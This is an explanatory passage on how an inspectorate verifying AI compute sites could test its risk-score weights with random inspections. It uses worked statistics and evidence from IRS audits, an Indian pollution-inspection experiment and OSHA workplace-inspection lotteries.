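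Suppose inspectors find gaps on 15 of the targeted visits and five of the random ones, a ratio of 3. If gaps followed the risk scores, the ratio would be about 4.6, because the average probability of a violation is 4.6% at the targeted sites and 1% at the random ones. A ratio of 3 implies that gaps are about four times as common at flagged sites as elsewhere, whereas the scores imply that flagged sites are nine times as risky. The inspectorate should therefore narrow the difference in weights, to the extent that gaps indicate violations. A ratio close to 1 would mean the scores did not predict gaps.

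It should move only part of the way, because with only 20 findings the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.6. Even that range is too narrow, since the targeted visits return to the same ten flagged sites every year, and one careless operator could account for five of the 15 gaps.

The comparison is valid only if inspectors search equally thoroughly on targeted and random visits. If they found 80% of the gaps on targeted visits and 40% on random ones, targeting would seem to double the rate of findings even if every site were the same. The inspectorate should therefore count only what inspectors find through the standard checks and leave out anything they find by following up a tip.

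Keeping flagged sites in the lottery makes it possible to check whether inspectors treat targeted and random visits differently. They probably do if they often find gaps on targeted visits to flagged sites but hardly ever on random visits to the same sites. Five such random visits in five years would be enough to detect only a large difference, but without flagged sites in the lottery the comparison would be impossible.

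### What clean visits can show

Serious violations should be much rarer than gaps in a register, so inspectors may find none to compare. Suppose inspectors make ten random visits a year for five years and find no violation. If a share r of sites had violations and inspectors always recognized them, the chance of 50 clean visits would be (1 − r)⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when r is about 6%, so the inspectorate can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 6%.

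Dividing 3 by the number of clean visits gives nearly the same answer. With an 80% find rate, 50 visits count as only 40 perfect ones, so the limit rises to 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5%. Lowering the limit to 1%, the rate in the running example, would take 375 clean random visits, or more than 37 years at ten a year.

The limits for separate groups are weaker still. About 30 of the 50 random visits would be to unflagged sites, which gives a limit of 12.5% for that group. The scores imply a one third of 1% probability of a violation at each of those sites. Five clean years would be consistent with both that estimate and seven violations among the 60 unflagged sites.

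Clean visits are also ambiguous, because the scores may be useless or there may have been nothing to find. Suppose the inspectorate initially thinks its scores are equally likely to be accurate or useless. If a new violation occurs every year for five years, the mixed design has a 5% chance of missing all five with accurate scores and a 42% chance with useless ones. An inspectorate that knew these violations had occurred, but found none of them, should therefore lower its confidence in the scores from 50% to 11%. If it instead thought there was a 90% chance that every site had complied throughout, its confidence should fall only to 49%.

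Record errors are common, so the inspectorate can test the weights against them sooner than against serious violations. This test validates the weights only if sites with more errors are also more likely to have serious violations, and the inspectorate can't check that until it has found some violations. If careful violators made fewer errors than compliant operators, a score adjusted to predict errors would send inspectors to the wrong sites. Missing chips are a better substitute for violations in this test than typing errors are.

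The denominator of each likelihood ratio, which is how often the indicator appears at compliant sites, is easier to check. The earlier ratio of 12 for a power anomaly was based on assumed rates of 60% at violating sites and 5% at compliant ones. If nearly all declared sites comply, the rate across all sites is close to the rate at compliant sites, and meters can measure it without a visit. Suppose 20 of the 100 sites show the anomaly, and inspectors who visit some of them find innocent explanations. Even if it has never found a violation, the inspectorate can then lower the ratio from 12 to 3, which reduces the probability of a violation after an anomaly from 11% to 3%.

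The 60% figure is harder to test. A cooperative government could stage a mock violation at one of its own sites without telling the analysts or the inspectors which one. This would test both the signal and the find rate, although the government might not reveal its best concealment methods.

### What tax audits show

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) already runs random audits alongside its targeted ones. It randomly selects about 15,000 tax returns a year for research audits, and uses the results to estimate how much tax people underpay and to train one of its main risk scores. It doesn't use targeted audits for either purpose, which protects the score from the feedback loop.

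Research audits examine a return almost line by line, while targeted audits concentrate on particular issues, so the two programs wouldn't pass the equal-depth test. Comparing their raw findings would make targeting look worse than it is. When inspectors treat random visits as a formality, the comparison instead overstates how well targeting works.

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* used the research audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate different selection rules. After two initial years of random selection, each rule chose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. The table shows the total underpaid tax that four of the rules found, the average size of the error in their estimates of mean underpayment, and how often an audit found less than $200.

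| Rule | Tax found | Average error in the estimate | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 36.5% |
| Same, with 10% random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 38.3% |
| Draw weighted by risk | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 37.6% |

Replacing a tenth of the targeted audits with random ones cut the error in the estimate by more than half. Revenue fell by about 5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

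The risk-weighted draw sorted returns into bins by predicted risk, favored the riskier bins, and drew at random within each bin. Because the researchers knew every return's chance of selection, they could correct for the uneven sampling by dividing each finding by that chance. An AI inspectorate could do the same. Suppose the mixed design sends inspectors to ten flagged, four middle and six unflagged sites in one year, and they find gaps at four flagged sites, one middle site and one unflagged site. Each finding at a flagged site counts as one site, the one at a middle site counts as 7.5, and the one at an unflagged site, which had a 10% chance of selection, counts as ten. The corrected estimate is 4 + 7.5 + 10, or 21.5 sites out of 100. Without the correction, gaps at six of the 20 inspected sites would give a rate of 30%.

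The corrected estimate is right on average but can change a lot from one sample to the next. One more gap at an unflagged site would raise it to 31.5. In the IRS simulation, estimates from the weighted draw varied about twice as much as those from a purely random sample of the same size.

The simulation also gives some reason to doubt that a self-confirming score does much harm. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment brought in the most money, though its lead over the next best rules was within the range of chance. The rule probably did well because it selected a varied set of returns unintentionally, as the taxpayers changed every year and the predictions were often wrong. An inspectorate with the same 100 sites every year, and no random years at the start, would get much less of this variety.

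Targeting also brought in 3.4 times as much tax as random selection, but it raised the share of audits that found at least $200 only from 47% to 63.5%. The share of audits is the closer comparison for the running example, which counts detected violations. A score that finds the largest violations can still be valuable to an AI inspectorate, but the gain in tax revenue would be a poor forecast of how much weighting raises expected detection.

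### What workplace and factory inspections show

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) compared random inspections with those a regulator chose itself. The researchers worked with an environmental regulator in India to double the inspection rate at a group of industrial plants, and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. The plants complied only slightly more than before. The random visits also found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator had chosen.

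The regulator concentrated its inspections on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, which might receive ten a year, while half of all plants received less than one. Using a model based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the regulator's chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have, even though they judged its information about pollution to be poor. Evidently, even poor information can make targeting much more effective when a few plants cause much of the harm. The result is also a reason not to replace experienced inspectors' judgment with a new formula before random visits have shown which works better.

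California's workplace safety program selected some firms in high-injury industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that inspectors had not visited. According to the Department of Labor, which reviewed the study, injuries fell by 9.5% and the cost of injury claims fell by 26% after a random inspection, with no detectable effect on sales, employment or firm survival.

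The review rated the evidence as only moderate. The researchers didn't know which firms had been in the lottery but not selected, so they built a comparison group by matching on industry, region and other characteristics. Inspectors also had some discretion over whether to visit the selected firms. An AI inspectorate could avoid both problems by archiving the full list of sites before each draw and recording every selected site that inspectors did not visit.

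A federal program offered a stronger test. From 1999 to 2014, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) listed the workplaces with the highest reported injury rates. When a local office couldn't inspect every workplace on its list, a computer randomly selected as many as the office could handle. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimated that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction.

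*A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which supported the research, reports a lower estimate from the analysis the researchers had planned in advance. Selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3%, just short of statistical significance, and each completed inspection prevented about 0.8 injuries. This lower figure covers four years and does not adjust for the 24% of unselected workplaces that OSHA later inspected anyway.

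Johnson and colleagues then used the lottery to compare targeting rules. They trained statistical models on half the data and tested them on the other half, using 250 different splits. They found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where an inspection was expected to prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the highest predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many. The gains were similar when the models used only data from before the test years, which is the more realistic test for any new set of weights.

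The lottery covered only workplaces already on the high-injury lists, so it couldn't show whether employers that reported few injuries were safe or just reporting badly. A commentary from the Center for Progressive Reform, a US policy group, argued that targeting by injury rate alone led OSHA to many fully compliant firms and missed dangerous ones that reported inaccurately. OSHA did add some employers to its lists because they had reported very low rates or had not replied. An AI inspectorate could similarly make extra random visits to sites whose records look unusually clean, though a lottery among all declared sites would reach some of them even without those visits.

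### From many firms to one government

These programs had plenty of violations to learn from. At the rate in the IRS simulation, 600 random audits would produce about 280 findings of $200 or more in a year. In the running example, 50 random visits over five years would turn up 0.4 violations on average. The studies are good evidence that an inspectorate can test its weights with random inspections when violations are common, but the same test won't work for a violation that inspectors may never find.

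OSHA also had the advantage of seeing results at workplaces it had not inspected, because all employers in its survey had to report injuries. Johnson and colleagues could therefore check their predictions against later injuries at uninspected workplaces. The predictions were as accurate for listed workplaces outside the lottery as for those in it. No comparable report exists for a hidden training run. The nearest equivalents are leaks, intelligence that emerges years later, and the release of a model that the declared chips could not have trained. An inspectorate should compare any such evidence with its old scores when it appears.

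The violators in these studies were also less likely to be hiding from inspectors. Blanc and Faure (2018) noted in *Smart Enforcement* that, according to criminological research, many environmental violations result from a lack of information or knowledge. A firm that doesn't understand a rule has no reason to hide its violations. Its size, industry and history may predict its behavior well for years, while a deliberately cheating government would try to make those signals misleading.

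Studies that use old inspection data to evaluate a new targeting rule have to assume that violators won't respond to the change. Johnson and colleagues tested this assumption. Workplaces with injury rates just above OSHA's cutoff were 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected within about two years than those just below it. But among workplaces that were not inspected, injuries were no lower above the cutoff than below. Employers also did not seem to adjust their reports to stay under the cutoff. This would have been difficult, because the cutoff usually changed from year to year and depended on injuries from two years before. OSHA also did not tell employers they were on the inspection list until an inspector arrived.

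A government that controls all 100 sites can see the pattern much better and has more to gain from using it. Its sites also don't provide separate tests of honesty, as sites run by different firms would. If it decides to cheat, it may use one site and keep the other 99 clean. That 1% violation rate is well below the 7.5% limit that five clean years can establish, so a long run of clean visits is weak evidence that such a government isn't cheating.

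Revising the weights can change where a government cheats. If the inspectorate lowers the weight on military links because military sites have had few gaps, the government may move a violation to one of them. Findings from before the change would then show only where the government used to cheat. The inspectorate should therefore continue the random visits after each revision and analyze the new results separately before combining them with the old ones. It should also change the weights in small steps and keep the random floor even if the scores appear to be working.
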